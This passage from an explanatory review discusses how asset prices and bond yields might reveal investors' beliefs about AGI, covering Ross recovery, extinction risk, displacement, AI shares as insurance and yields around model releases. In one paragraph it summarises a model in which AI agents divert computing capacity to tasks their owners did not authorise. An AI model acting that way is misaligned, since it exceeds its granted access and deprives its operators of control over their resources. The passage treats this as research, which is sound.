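The errors arise because this economy violates transition independence. Under that assumption, the kernel for staying in a state is δ × h_i/h_i, which equals δ, so it must be the same before and after AGI. In this economy it is β × G₁^−γ before and β × G₂^−γ after. The method can include growth in δ without causing an error when the two growth rates are equal, but no single δ can fit both states when they differ. The method attributes the high interest rate after AGI to impatience and applies the same degree of impatience before AGI. It therefore attributes too much of the low price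 of the no-AGI claim to impatience and too little to the chance of AGI. With 10% growth, it recovers a δ of 0.81, as if people valued a dollar next year at 19% less than a dollar today even when they expected to be no richer. In Borovička and colleagues' terms, the change in growth gives the kernel a martingale component.

When recovery has no solution, a researcher at least learns that transition independence fails. If it held, d would equal δ and a would equal δ × (1 − p), so d would always be greater than a. Prices with a greater than d therefore prove that the assumption is false. But a researcher who recovered 7% when the true probability was 20% would have no such sign that anything was wrong.

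### Ross's treatment of absorbing states

Ross considered an absorbing state in the 2011 working paper. If the economy can move freely among all the other states, the equations have a strictly positive solution when the price of staying in the absorbing state is greater than the positive eigenvalue for the other states. With only one other state, that eigenvalue is a, so the condition is that d is greater than a.

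The general version matters if the economy also has recessions before AGI. In the earlier economy with normal times and recession, the largest eigenvalue was 0.98. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year in either state, and prices were otherwise the same, all four pre-AGI prices would fall by 5% and the eigenvalue would be 0.931. For recovery to work, a riskless bond after AGI would have to cost more than 93.1 cents, so its interest rate would have to be below about 7.4%.

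In the published version, Ross reduced this result to a footnote, where he wrote that an earlier draft had shown the theorem also holds with an absorbing state. The footnote leaves out the condition on prices, which can easily fail if growth is fast after AGI. Someone who relied on the footnote might therefore wrongly assume that AGI poses no special problem.

If we allow a tiny chance that the world loses AGI again, every state can lead to every other and the theorem guarantees a unique solution, but that solution can be much further from the truth than a sensible guess. Suppose that the true chance of AGI is 2% a year, consumption grows by 10% in the year it arrives and every year afterwards, and a claim that pays out if the world loses AGI costs a tenth of a cent. The method then recovers a yearly chance of AGI of 0.015%. It also implies that a world with AGI has a 12% chance of losing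 it each year, and that an extra dollar is worth 113 times as much after AGI as before.

### If AGI causes human extinction

Suppose instead that state 2 is human extinction. Nobody could spend a claim's payout after extinction, so b and d are both zero. The only price left is a, which now equals the price of a riskless bond before AGI.

If that bond costs 92.3 cents, growth is 2% and γ is 2, then (1 − p) × β must be 0.96. Each of these combinations fits the price exactly:

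| Yearly chance of extinction | Rate at which people discount the future |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 1% |

Longer bonds don't help separate impatience from extinction risk, because a two-year bond costs a², a three-year bond costs a³, and so on, whichever combination of the two is true. Someone who might not be alive next year and someone who is impatient both put a low value on a dollar next year. Ross's method attributes the whole effect to impatience and recovers a 0% chance of extinction.

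This failure comes from Ross's assumption that no possible state has a price of zero. The assumption is normally reasonable, because a claim that cost nothing and might pay a dollar would be an arbitrage opportunity. But a claim that pays only if humanity goes extinct can have a price of zero, because nobody would be alive to use the money.

The method does better if AGI might cause extinction but might also leave survivors who still trade. Suppose that each year has a 15% chance of AGI that people survive and a 5% chance of extinction. Growth is 2% for as long as people survive, and there is no further danger after AGI. Bonds in the surviving world then provide a separate measure of impatience, and 1 − a/d is 20%. That is the correct chance that the pre-AGI world ends, but the method treats all of it as the chance of AGI that people survive. It also underestimates k by a quarter, because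 it divides the price of the 15% outcome by 20% instead of 15%.

### Economies that never return

Real economies change gradually, so two states can't describe them well. A process is *recurrent* if it keeps returning to where it has been, and *transient* if it eventually leaves for good. *Ross Recovery with Recurrent and Transient Processes* (Park, 2014) examined both kinds for an economy that depends on one continuously changing quantity, such as an interest rate or a share price.

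Recovery works if investors believe the quantity is recurrent, as in the earlier extensions of Ross's theorem. Park shows that if they believe it is transient, recovery is impossible without further information. It can be enough to know the rate at which investors discount the future and one extreme that the quantity will not drift towards.

Park's formulas for a share price show how much depends on that information. Consider a share that pays no dividends, with a volatility of 20% a year and a riskless rate of 4%. All the following beliefs are consistent with the same option prices:

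| Assumption about the share price | Discount rate | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps returning to past levels | 4.5% | 2% |
| It never drifts to zero | 4% | 4% |
| It never drifts to zero | 2% | 6.5% |

The recurrence assumption gives a unique answer, but it implies that investors expect a lower return from a risky share than from a riskless bond. Park suggests using the yield on very long-term bonds as the discount rate. In this example, that rate gives the second row, where investors expect no reward for risk.

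*The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels* (Park, 2015) extends the analysis to economies that depend on several quantities. If even one of them is transient, the whole economy is transient, no matter how many others are not. In Park's example, the S&P 500's volatility and an interest rate keep returning to normal levels but the index itself doesn't, so the economy is transient.

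For a transient economy, Park proves that recovery amounts to choosing a discount rate and a belief about where the economy will end up. In one example, investors expect two share prices to grow without limit. Infinitely many sets of beliefs fit the market prices, and a researcher can choose among them only if she knows how the growth of the two shares will compare in the very long run. Someone using prices to study AGI would similarly have to start with a view of the distant future, which is part of what she hoped to learn.

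Park's processes drift away gradually, so the results don't strictly cover a sudden jump to AGI. In the two-state model, however, outside information plays a similar role. A researcher who knew β, γ and the growth rate before AGI could calculate the chance of AGI from a, without needing b or d. With a at 92.3 cents, a β of 0.98 and a γ of 2, she would get the correct answer, 2%. But if she thought β was 0.97, she would get 1%, and if she thought γ was 3, she would get almost zero.

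### The prices that recovery would need

Ross's method needs d, the price of a bond in a world with AGI, which doesn't exist yet. We can't infer d from the interest rate on today's bonds, because a one-year bond bought today costs a + b, which depends on the chance that AGI will arrive during the year.

A suitable claim could reveal d in advance. If a claim paid a dollar in two years on condition that AGI arrived within one year, it would cost b × d, and dividing by b would give d. Without such a claim, a researcher could compare maturities, as Ross did for the stock market. A claim that pays in two years if AGI has arrived by then costs

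ab + bd

because AGI could arrive in either the second year or the first. Someone who knew this price, a and b could solve for d, as long as the chance of AGI was the same in both years.

The calculation is extremely sensitive to price errors when AGI is unlikely. In the most favourable case, with growth of 2% throughout and a true chance of 2% a year, the one-year AGI claim costs 1.88 cents and the two-year claim costs 3.51 cents. If the two-year price were a tenth of a cent too high, the recovered chance would be 7.2%. If it were a tenth of a cent too low, the equations would have no positive solution.

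Share-index options are the nearest listed substitute for claims on AGI, but they don't extend far enough ahead, and Ross's method treats any boom in the index as reversible. In Ross's recovered probabilities, an index 57% above its starting level has an 87% chance of being at that level three months later and a 13% chance of being lower. It can't be higher, because 57% is the top of the range. If AGI made share prices rise fivefold, the method would put the result in this top state and treat it as a boom likely to fade within a few years. The index meets the requirement that every state be reachable because share prices can fall again, but this also makes it a bad stand-in for something permanent.

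### Whether Generalized Recovery would help

Jensen and colleagues' method removes two of these obstacles. It doesn't require the economy to be able to return to earlier states, and it allows the chance of AGI to change from year to year. The second change matters because few people think AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years.

If the chance happens to be constant, their equations for the two-state model give the same answer as Ross's, with δ equal to d and a recovered chance of 1 − a/d. The method therefore makes the same error when AGI changes the growth rate.

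When the chance of AGI varies from year to year, prices for two dates may not be enough. Suppose growth is 2% throughout and the chance of AGI is 20% in the first year and 21% in the second. Two positive solutions then fit the prices: the correct one, and one that puts the first-year chance at 4.8% and makes an extra dollar worth five times as much after AGI as before. Both look possible, but a price for a third date would rule out the wrong one unless the third-year chance happened to be about 22.3%. In the published version of their work, Jensen and colleagues accordingly describe recovery as feasible when there are more maturities than states.

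Faster growth after AGI makes that requirement impossible to meet. If consumption grows by 10% a year after AGI and 2% before, people in 2036 will be about 70% richer if AGI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2035. Their marginal utility will also differ, so each possible arrival year has to be a separate state. Ten years ahead there are eleven states, one for each arrival year and one for no AGI. Each later date adds another state, so there are always more states than dates.

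A researcher who assumed a formula for marginal utility, as Jensen and colleagues do for growing economies, would still need prices for claims that distinguish between arrival years. She would also have to specify how much investors would consume at each date for every possible arrival year.

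## Would investors be richer or poorer if AGI arrived?

Ross's method can't supply a reliable k for AGI, so anyone who wants to turn a price into a belief has to estimate what AGI would do to investors' consumption. An investor consumes some share of the economy's total. If AGI multiplies the total by M and her share by φ, then with constant relative risk aversion

k = (M × φ)^−γ

As before, q* understates her probability of AGI if AGI makes her richer (M × φ above one) and overstates it if AGI makes her poorer. If AGI doubles total consumption, she is poorer only if she loses more than half her share. The formula doesn't apply to outcomes where nobody is alive to spend money or nobody needs it.

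### Abundance

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) explains why M could be very large. It considers transformative AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Today machines need workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before unless workers also become more productive. If machines could replace workers, the economy could keep growing just by building more chips and robots. Growiec and Prettner think output growth could then approach the historical growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year.

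Suppose AGI arrives in 2031 and the economy grows by 20% a year until 2036, instead of 2%. Total consumption in 2036 will be 2.25 times what it would have been without AGI. If an investor keeps her share of consumption and has a γ of 2, k is about 0.2. The AGI claim from the opening example, whose q* is 20%, then implies a belief of 56%, or 87% if γ is 4. She could lose 55% of her share and still be slightly better off than without AGI.

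Growiec and Prettner don't expect wages to rise with this growth. People would keep their jobs only while they cost less than machines, and machines would keep getting cheaper. So investors' gains would have to come from what they own. The growth rate depends on the assumption that energy and other inputs don't limit the economy.

### Displacement

Even an investor who owns a fund of every listed company might not benefit from AGI, because much of the profit from a new technology can go to companies that aren't listed or don't exist yet.

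*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) bases a theory of share prices on this problem. In the model, innovation takes profits from existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Existing investors would like to buy a stake in the newcomers' gains, but they can't trade with people who haven't entered the economy yet. Innovation therefore exposes them all to a risk, called *displacement risk*, that they can't fully insure against. Gârleanu and his colleagues estimated the size of this risk from differences in consumption between generations of households, and the estimates supported the model.

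The theory helps explain why "growth" shares, which are expensive because investors expect large future profits, have earned less on average than cheaper "value" shares. Growth shares do relatively well when innovation speeds up, so investors accept a lower return in exchange for some protection against that risk.

The history of the S&P 500 also shows displacement. Gârleanu and Panageas (2017), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, found that the index's dividends per share had grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than total dividends in the economy. Most of the gap comes from new companies joining the index. A fund that tracks the index has to sell some existing holdings to buy each newcomer, whose price by then already includes much of its expected success. Over 30 years, a two-point gap leaves dividends per share about 45% lower than if they had kept pace.

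Even the families on the 2003 Forbes list came to hold a smaller share of billionaires' wealth. Gârleanu and Panageas followed them until 2016 and found that the median family's wealth grew about as fast as the index. The families' combined wealth roughly doubled, while the wealth of all billionaires quadrupled because new people joined the list.

But the families did end up richer. Their experience is evidence that φ can be well below one, but not that M × φ can be. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model, the marginal investor gains from faster innovation if founders and early investors share nearly all of their gains and risks, but she may lose if they keep most of them.

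### Outcomes with a price of zero

A claim on AGI can be almost worthless even if AGI is likely. If AGI made everyone a hundred times richer and γ were 2, an extra dollar would be worth one ten-thousandth as much as without AGI. If investors thought this had a 50% chance of happening by 2036, q* would be 0.01%, and a claim paying one dollar if it happened would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

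If an extra dollar had no value, both k and q* would be zero. The formula for p would then be zero divided by zero, and any belief would fit the price.

As in the two-state model, a claim that pays only if humans go extinct has a price of zero. Suppose an investor sees a 15% chance of AGI that people survive, a 35% chance of AGI that kills everyone, and a 50% chance of no AGI. If survivors would consume the same amount with or without AGI, the risk-neutral probability of AGI is 15 ÷ (15 + 50), or 23%, even though the investor believes the total chance of AGI is 50%.

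Growiec and Prettner discuss outcomes in which AI takes control and people survive but permanently lose their power over resources. The survivors might value an extra dollar highly, but a financial claim would be worthless to them if nobody would honour it.

Share prices can also fail to reflect the risk of a much smaller disaster. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents divert computing capacity to tasks the owners didn't authorise. Diverting more capacity raises the chance of an accident that destroys the same fraction of workers' and owners' income. Suppose the accident would leave everyone with three-quarters of their income, and investors have a γ of 1. Dividends would be three-quarters as large, but each dollar would be worth four-thirds as much to shareholders. These effects cancel, so a share is worth the same however likely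 the accident is.

### AI shares as insurance

People who fear being displaced by AI will pay extra for assets that do well if that happens. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that this partly explains the high prices of AI shares.

Chen's model has a representative household, which is the marginal investor in listed shares, and a group of AI owners. The owners hold founders' stakes and other private AI equity that the household can't buy. Each year there is a chance p of a *singularity*, which Chen defines as a sudden jump in AI productivity that displaces the typical investor's income and consumption. A singularity is a narrower event than AGI and can happen more than once.

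A singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share, so M × φ is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. With a γ of 4, k is 3.16. Both figures match those for the investor in the opening example who expected AGI to cut her consumption by a quarter.

Before any singularity, AI shares pay 15% of all dividends. The first singularity raises this to 32%. Since total dividends also rise by half, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other dividends become only 1.2 times as large. Chen's formula for the ratio of a share's price to its yearly dividend is

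price ÷ dividend = A ÷ (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × k × Γ]

Normal growth, g, is 2% a year, β is a discount factor of 0.96, ξ is the chance that a singularity causes extinction, and Γ is the factor by which a singularity multiplies the share's dividend. A is the value today of next year's dividend, relative to this year's. The dividend after that is worth A², and so on, and these values add up to A ÷ (1 − A). In the square brackets, a normal year counts in proportion to its probability, while a singularity counts for more because dividends are Γ times as large and each dollar is worth k times as much.

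If p is 0.5% and there is no extinction risk, A for other shares is

0.9046 × [0.995 + 0.005 × 3.16 × 1.2] = 0.917

and they trade at about 11.1 times dividends.

The formula is only approximate for AI shares. It assumes that every singularity multiplies their dividends by 3.2, which can't continue indefinitely because their fraction of all dividends can't keep doubling. At a p of 1%, the approximation gives a price of 76 times dividends, but the exact answer is 26.5 times.

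We can find the exact price of AI shares by subtracting the value of the other shares from that of the whole market. Total dividends grow by the same factor of 1.5 in every singularity, so the formula is exact for the market as a whole. With p at 0.5%, the market is worth 11.75 times total dividends. The other shares pay 85% of those dividends and are priced at 11.09 times their own, so they are worth 0.85 × 11.09, or 9.42, times total dividends. AI shares account for the remaining 2.32 and pay 15% of total dividends, so their price is 2.32 ÷ 0.15, or about 15.5, times their own dividends. Chen gets the same figure by working backwards through a sequence of possible singularities.

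| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In this model, AI shares can cost twice as much as other shares, relative to dividends, even if investors put the yearly chance of a singularity at 1%, which adds up to less than 10% over a decade. The yearly risk-neutral probability would be 3.1%, about three times the probability investors believe.

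Extinction risk narrows the gap between the price-dividend ratios of AI shares and other shares, because AI shares can't insure people who don't survive. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the chance of a singularity in which AI shares pay off falls by a fifth. If every singularity killed everyone, the two ratios would be the same, however likely a singularity was.

### The same valuation with richer investors

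Chen's result depends on the household becoming poorer. The next table shows what happens in the same model, without extinction, if the household keeps more of its share.

| Household consumption in a singularity | k | AI shares, price ÷ dividend, if p is 1% | Other shares, price ÷ dividend, if p is 1% | Yearly p that would give a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 3.16 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 1% |
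| Stays the same | 1 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 3.9% |
| Rises by 50% | 0.20 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 65% |

If consumption rises by half, a singularity makes AI dividends 3.2 times as large but each dollar only a fifth as valuable, so the possibility of a singularity lowers the price of AI shares. A ratio of 2 would require a yearly probability of 65%, at which AI shares would trade at less than twice their dividends. So in this model, an abundance in which the household keeps its share can't explain expensive AI shares. They would need another explanation, such as large profits that don't depend on a singularity.

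Harsher displacement can leave AI shares without a finite price. In another of Chen's examples, total consumption rises tenfold, but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves and k is 16. If a singularity has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the price of AI shares is no longer finite once the yearly chance of a singularity exceeds about 0.07%.

### The paper's standing

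AI agents wrote the paper, apart from a preface and an appendix about how they did it. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a short outline and 25 tests. The agents revised their draft repeatedly but never passed all the tests at once, and Chen corrected a few remaining errors by hand.

In the preface, Chen says that one of the three main propositions is incorrect as written because it holds only without extinction risk. Under that proposition, a sufficiently risk-averse household that couldn't insure against displacement would block AI development, even if a good singularity was more likely than a bad one. The share valuations don't depend on this proposition and can be checked from the formula.

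The model's economic assumptions are a bigger problem. It assumes that dividends on listed shares equal total consumption, which leaves nothing for wages or the profits of private AI companies. Chen therefore assumes the fall in the household's share rather than explaining it.

The general level of prices is also far from reality. With a p of 0.5%, Chen's parameters imply a riskless interest rate of about 11.5% a year and a price of 11 times dividends for ordinary shares. The S&P 500's dividend yield of 1.06% in May 2026 means a price of about 94 times dividends. (Companies also return money by buying back their own shares, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.)

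Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ Composite has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, in line with the ratios in the model. But Chen acknowledges that the NASDAQ includes many companies with little connection to AI, that the S&P 500 includes many AI companies, and that some of the difference comes from higher earnings. The comparison therefore shows only that the theory is possible.

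### Who sets the price?

Chen's household lives largely on labour income, but the people who own most shares do not. *Capital Share Risk in U.S. Asset Pricing* (Lettau, Ludvigson and Ma, 2014) reports that in 2013 the 5% of American households with the most shares owned about 75% of the stock market by value. For the median household among the wealthiest 5%, wages were only 18% of income from capital.

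Suppose such a household consumes all its income, has a γ of 4 and loses all its wages to AGI. An 18% rise in its income from capital would make up for the lost wages. k is 0.12 if that income doubles and 31 if it halves because new companies take the profits of the old ones. For rich investors, the sign of the correction therefore depends much more on what happens to the assets they already own than on what happens to their jobs.

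Lettau and colleagues also provide evidence that these investors gained when income moved from workers to owners. The richest shareholders' part of national income tends to rise with capital's share, while that of the bottom 90% tends to fall. Between 1963 and 2013, assets that did well when capital's share rose also earned higher average returns, as we would expect if the marginal investor was richer at those times and valued an extra dollar less. If AGI moves income from labour to capital in the same way, k is probably below one.

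However, the finding may not extend to AI stocks. Differences in exposure to capital's share of income didn't explain why some industries' stocks earned more than others'. Past changes in capital's share were also small compared with those AGI might cause, and AGI could raise capital's share while destroying many existing companies.

Investors with large salaries have more to fear from AGI. *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, which uses American administrative data, finds that after a company's competitors innovate, its workers tend to earn less and face a greater risk of large income losses. But an industry's top workers tend to earn more when the industry innovates more, so AGI wouldn't necessarily hurt every well-paid employee.

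Salaried investors and rich shareholders can both be marginal, so a single price may reflect values of k on both sides of one.

### Would the insurance pay?

Displacement in Chen's model also requires that much of the gain go to equity that the public can't buy. Chen doesn't estimate how much AI equity this is, and assumes the 50% fall in the household's share. The public can already invest indirectly in some private AI companies, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. If a large private AI company sold shares to the public, the household could insure itself better, and the extra value of other AI shares should fall. The household still couldn't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet, so its insurance would be incomplete if some of the gain went to them.

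Existing AI shares may also fail to pay off. The leading companies could lose to newcomers, competition could give most of the gains to customers, or a government could take over the industry. In Chen's example, if there were a 62.5% chance that AI shares paid nothing after a singularity, their average dividend would grow by only 20%, the same as other shares' dividends. They would then offer little or no extra protection against displacement.

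Taxes could remove the need for insurance. Chen considers a tax on the AI owners' consumption after a singularity, with some of the money wasted before it reaches the household. Under Chen's main assumptions, a tax of about 20% would return the household's consumption to its previous level and make k equal to one. In the example where total consumption rises tenfold, a 30% tax would give the household 3.5 times what it had before, even with very high waste, and reduce k from 16 to less than 0.01. Investors who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about the sign of the correction because they expect different tax policies.

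### Which case do investors expect?

In principle, average returns could show whether investors see AI shares as insurance. With a p of 1% and no extinction risk, Chen's model implies an average return of 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares when a singularity makes the household poorer. If a singularity instead raises the household's consumption by half, AI shares pay off when money is less useful, so they have to return more than other shares, 15.6% compared with 13.8%.

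We can't yet use past returns to determine which is right, because these averages include the enormous gains in the year of a singularity, which hasn't happened. Changes in beliefs also affect returns. In the displacement case, an increase in p from 0.1% to 1% would multiply the price of AI shares by about two and a half, so they could do very well for years even if investors expected low returns from then on.

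A more direct approach would be to measure how the marginal investor's own consumption changes. *Heterogeneity and Asset Prices* (2023) develops a way to do this, using a model where investors demand a large reward for risk even though the economy's total output is completely predictable. Data on investors' consumption could show who gained from earlier technologies. For AGI, a researcher would need to find out what investors expect to consume after it arrives, for example by asking them. Past evidence on capital's share of income makes k below one more likely for the rich investors who own most stocks, provided that existing companies keep their profits and people's property rights survive.

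## Are bond yields a clearer signal than share prices?

A share price depends on what companies will earn as well as on how much investors will value the money, so anyone who wants to learn about AGI from AI shares has to guess who would profit from it. A riskless bond avoids that guess because investors know what it will pay. For example, an inflation-linked government bond might pay enough in ten years to buy what a dollar buys today, whether or not AGI has arrived. (Governments can default, so even these bonds are only approximately riskless.)

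Such a bond costs the same as the AGI claim and the no-AGI claim together, so its price, B, is the average value of the pricing kernel. Let B₀ be what the bond would cost if investors were certain that AGI wouldn't arrive. The kernel with AGI is k times the kernel without it, so

B = B₀ × [1 − p(1 − k)]

If AGI would make investors richer, k is below 1 and more confidence in AGI makes the bond cheaper. A cheaper bond has a higher *yield*, which is the yearly return from buying it today and holding it until it pays. If AGI would make investors poorer, more confidence raises the price and lowers the yield.

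Bond prices can also reflect the risk of extinction, since an investor who sees a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the repayment will pay 10% less for the bond.

Companies' profits don't appear in the formula at all. But k still does, and nobody can observe B₀.

### The Ramsey rule

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a promising way to forecast transformative AI. The paper considers both aligned AI, which makes global GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to become far richer or die soon, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

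The standard formula for this effect is the *Ramsey rule*. Suppose consumption is certain to grow at a rate g each year, and investors have constant relative risk aversion. The pricing kernel for one year is then β(1 + g)^−γ, which is also the price of a one-year bond. The real interest rate is approximately

r = ρ + γg

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Chow and his colleagues write 1/σ instead of γ. Their σ is the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which measures how willing people are to move consumption between years.

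If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would add about two percentage points to either rate.

Uncertainty about growth works in the opposite direction, because people save more as a precaution. If V is the variance of yearly growth, the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

If γ is 2, raising expected growth by one percentage point raises the interest rate by two percentage points. Increasing the standard deviation of growth from zero to ten percentage points would cancel that rise.

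In a January 2023 online essay that later became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how much different forecasts of transformative AI should raise the 30-year real rate. They assumed that growth would be 1.8% a year without transformative AI and 30% with it, and that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in 30-year real rate, percentage points |
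|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

In the main case, with a 45% chance by 2043, the rate rises from 2.8% to 5.9%. Whether the AI is aligned hardly affects this result, since changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The difference is small because a bond that pays off when people are extremely rich is worth almost as little to them as one that pays off after extinction. After 20 years of 30% growth, people would consume about 130 times as much as they would have without AI, so with a γ of 1 an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% as much to them.

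The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong. They leaned towards thinking markets were right. If real rates should have been three percentage points higher, they estimated that investors could have made about $1 trillion by betting against long-term US government bonds.

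That argument assumes that people who expect transformative AI would make the bet. The bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. A person who expects extinction could spend her savings instead, but one person's spending has almost no effect on world interest rates.

### Growth and interest rates in 89 countries

To test whether higher expected growth raises interest rates, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with forecasts of economic growth over the next ten years. They measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a larger sample of up to 89 countries, they took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation over the same ten years.

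When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 depending on the data and the time between forecasts. If we use 0.53 as γ in the Ramsey rule, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points, instead of 28 with γ = 1. Even a 15-point rise would be far outside anything in the data.

The evidence is much weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow and his colleagues excluded cases where expected GDP growth had changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, so their main estimates come from small revisions. The 2023 version of the paper describes the relationship as causal, but the section on patents that was supposed to show this was unfinished. Several earlier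 studies, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

Because there is hardly any direct evidence about how people respond to extinction risk, Chow and his colleagues rely on studies of people who learn that they will live longer or less long than they expected. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. If anything, these studies should understate the effect of extinction risk, because someone who expects to die young may still save for children who will outlive her.

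Chow and his colleagues also discuss cases where growth would not raise interest rates. If AGI led to a constant supply of new products that people badly wanted, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich they became. The same would be true if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with others, and everyone's consumption rose together. In both cases k would stay close to 1, and we could learn nothing about aligned AI from bond yields.

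### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises bond yields for any positive γ, but whether it raises or lowers share prices depends on the value of γ.

Suppose dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, for ever and without risk. In the dividend formula that Wachter and Wachter used, the price of a share divided by its dividend is then 1/(r − g). Substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

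price ÷ dividend ≈ 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Faster growth raises dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. If γ is above 1, the interest rate rises by more than the growth rate, so share prices fall relative to dividends. The next table uses a ρ of 2%.

| Growth per year | Price ÷ dividend, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| 2% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
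| 3% | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 5% | No finite price | 50 | 14 |

News of faster growth makes share prices fall when the elasticity σ is below one. Chow and his colleagues state this condition the wrong way round in both the essay and the paper, but their example is correct. They cite an estimate of 0.1 for σ and say it implies that share prices would fall strongly on such news.

Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below one. Chow and his colleagues estimate 1/σ at 0.53, which implies that σ is about 1.9. At that value, faster growth would raise share prices. But they put little weight on the exact number, so their data don't settle the question.

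They also distrust shares because extinction would make them worthless. Investors who expected both faster growth and a higher risk of extinction might therefore pay the same for shares as before. AI companies might also have promised to give up some of their profits, and they face the risks of government takeover and private competition that make their shares imperfect insurance.

Comparing AI shares with other shares would avoid part of the problem, since a change in interest rates affects both. But in Chen's model, the ratio of their prices also depends on k and on which companies would profit.

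### Yields around the release of new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study how yields change when investors get news about AI, so they don't need to know what yields would be without AI. Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

On average, yields on US government bonds fell around these release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders had early access to the models, which might explain the timing, but so might some other influence on yields.

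Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. They used the median forecast date for the first general AI system, which Metaculus defines as a single system that passes a demanding Turing test, has general robotic abilities and does well on several tests of knowledge. The date moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. The declines in yields were concentrated around the releases where it moved earlier. If investors had taken those releases as a sign of faster growth, the Ramsey rule would have predicted that yields would rise.

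With so few releases, a pattern like this could be a coincidence. To check, Andrews and Farboodi picked as many random dates in each year as there were releases, measured the change in yields around them, and repeated this 5,000 times. In a second test, they kept the release dates fixed but moved the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allowed for the fact that companies may time their releases in response to each other, but it left out releases after early July 2025.

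The table shows the *p-values* from these tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no connection with yields. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted the values because they tested many maturities.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
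| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the 17 releases and for the shorter period, but weaker otherwise. The releases were so close together, especially in 2025, that an average trading day falls within 30 days of about two of them. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect.

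Other events could also have affected the results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three made the results statistically insignificant. The pattern remained, at least for long maturities, when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic news, stock-market volatility and the general tone of news reports.

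They found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price around the same releases, apart from short periods early on. This fits the argument that higher profits and changes in the discount rate can pull share prices in different directions. But share prices also move much more than bond prices from day to day, which makes a small effect hard to find.

Yields didn't rise after bad news about AI, as one would expect if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases may not have been bad news. On a different Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "bad" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already almost certain by late 2023.

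### What lower yields would mean in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret their results using a model with a single representative investor. In this model, yields can fall because she expects slower growth, is less certain about growth, or thinks an *extreme outcome* is less likely. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar has no value, and k is zero in both cases.

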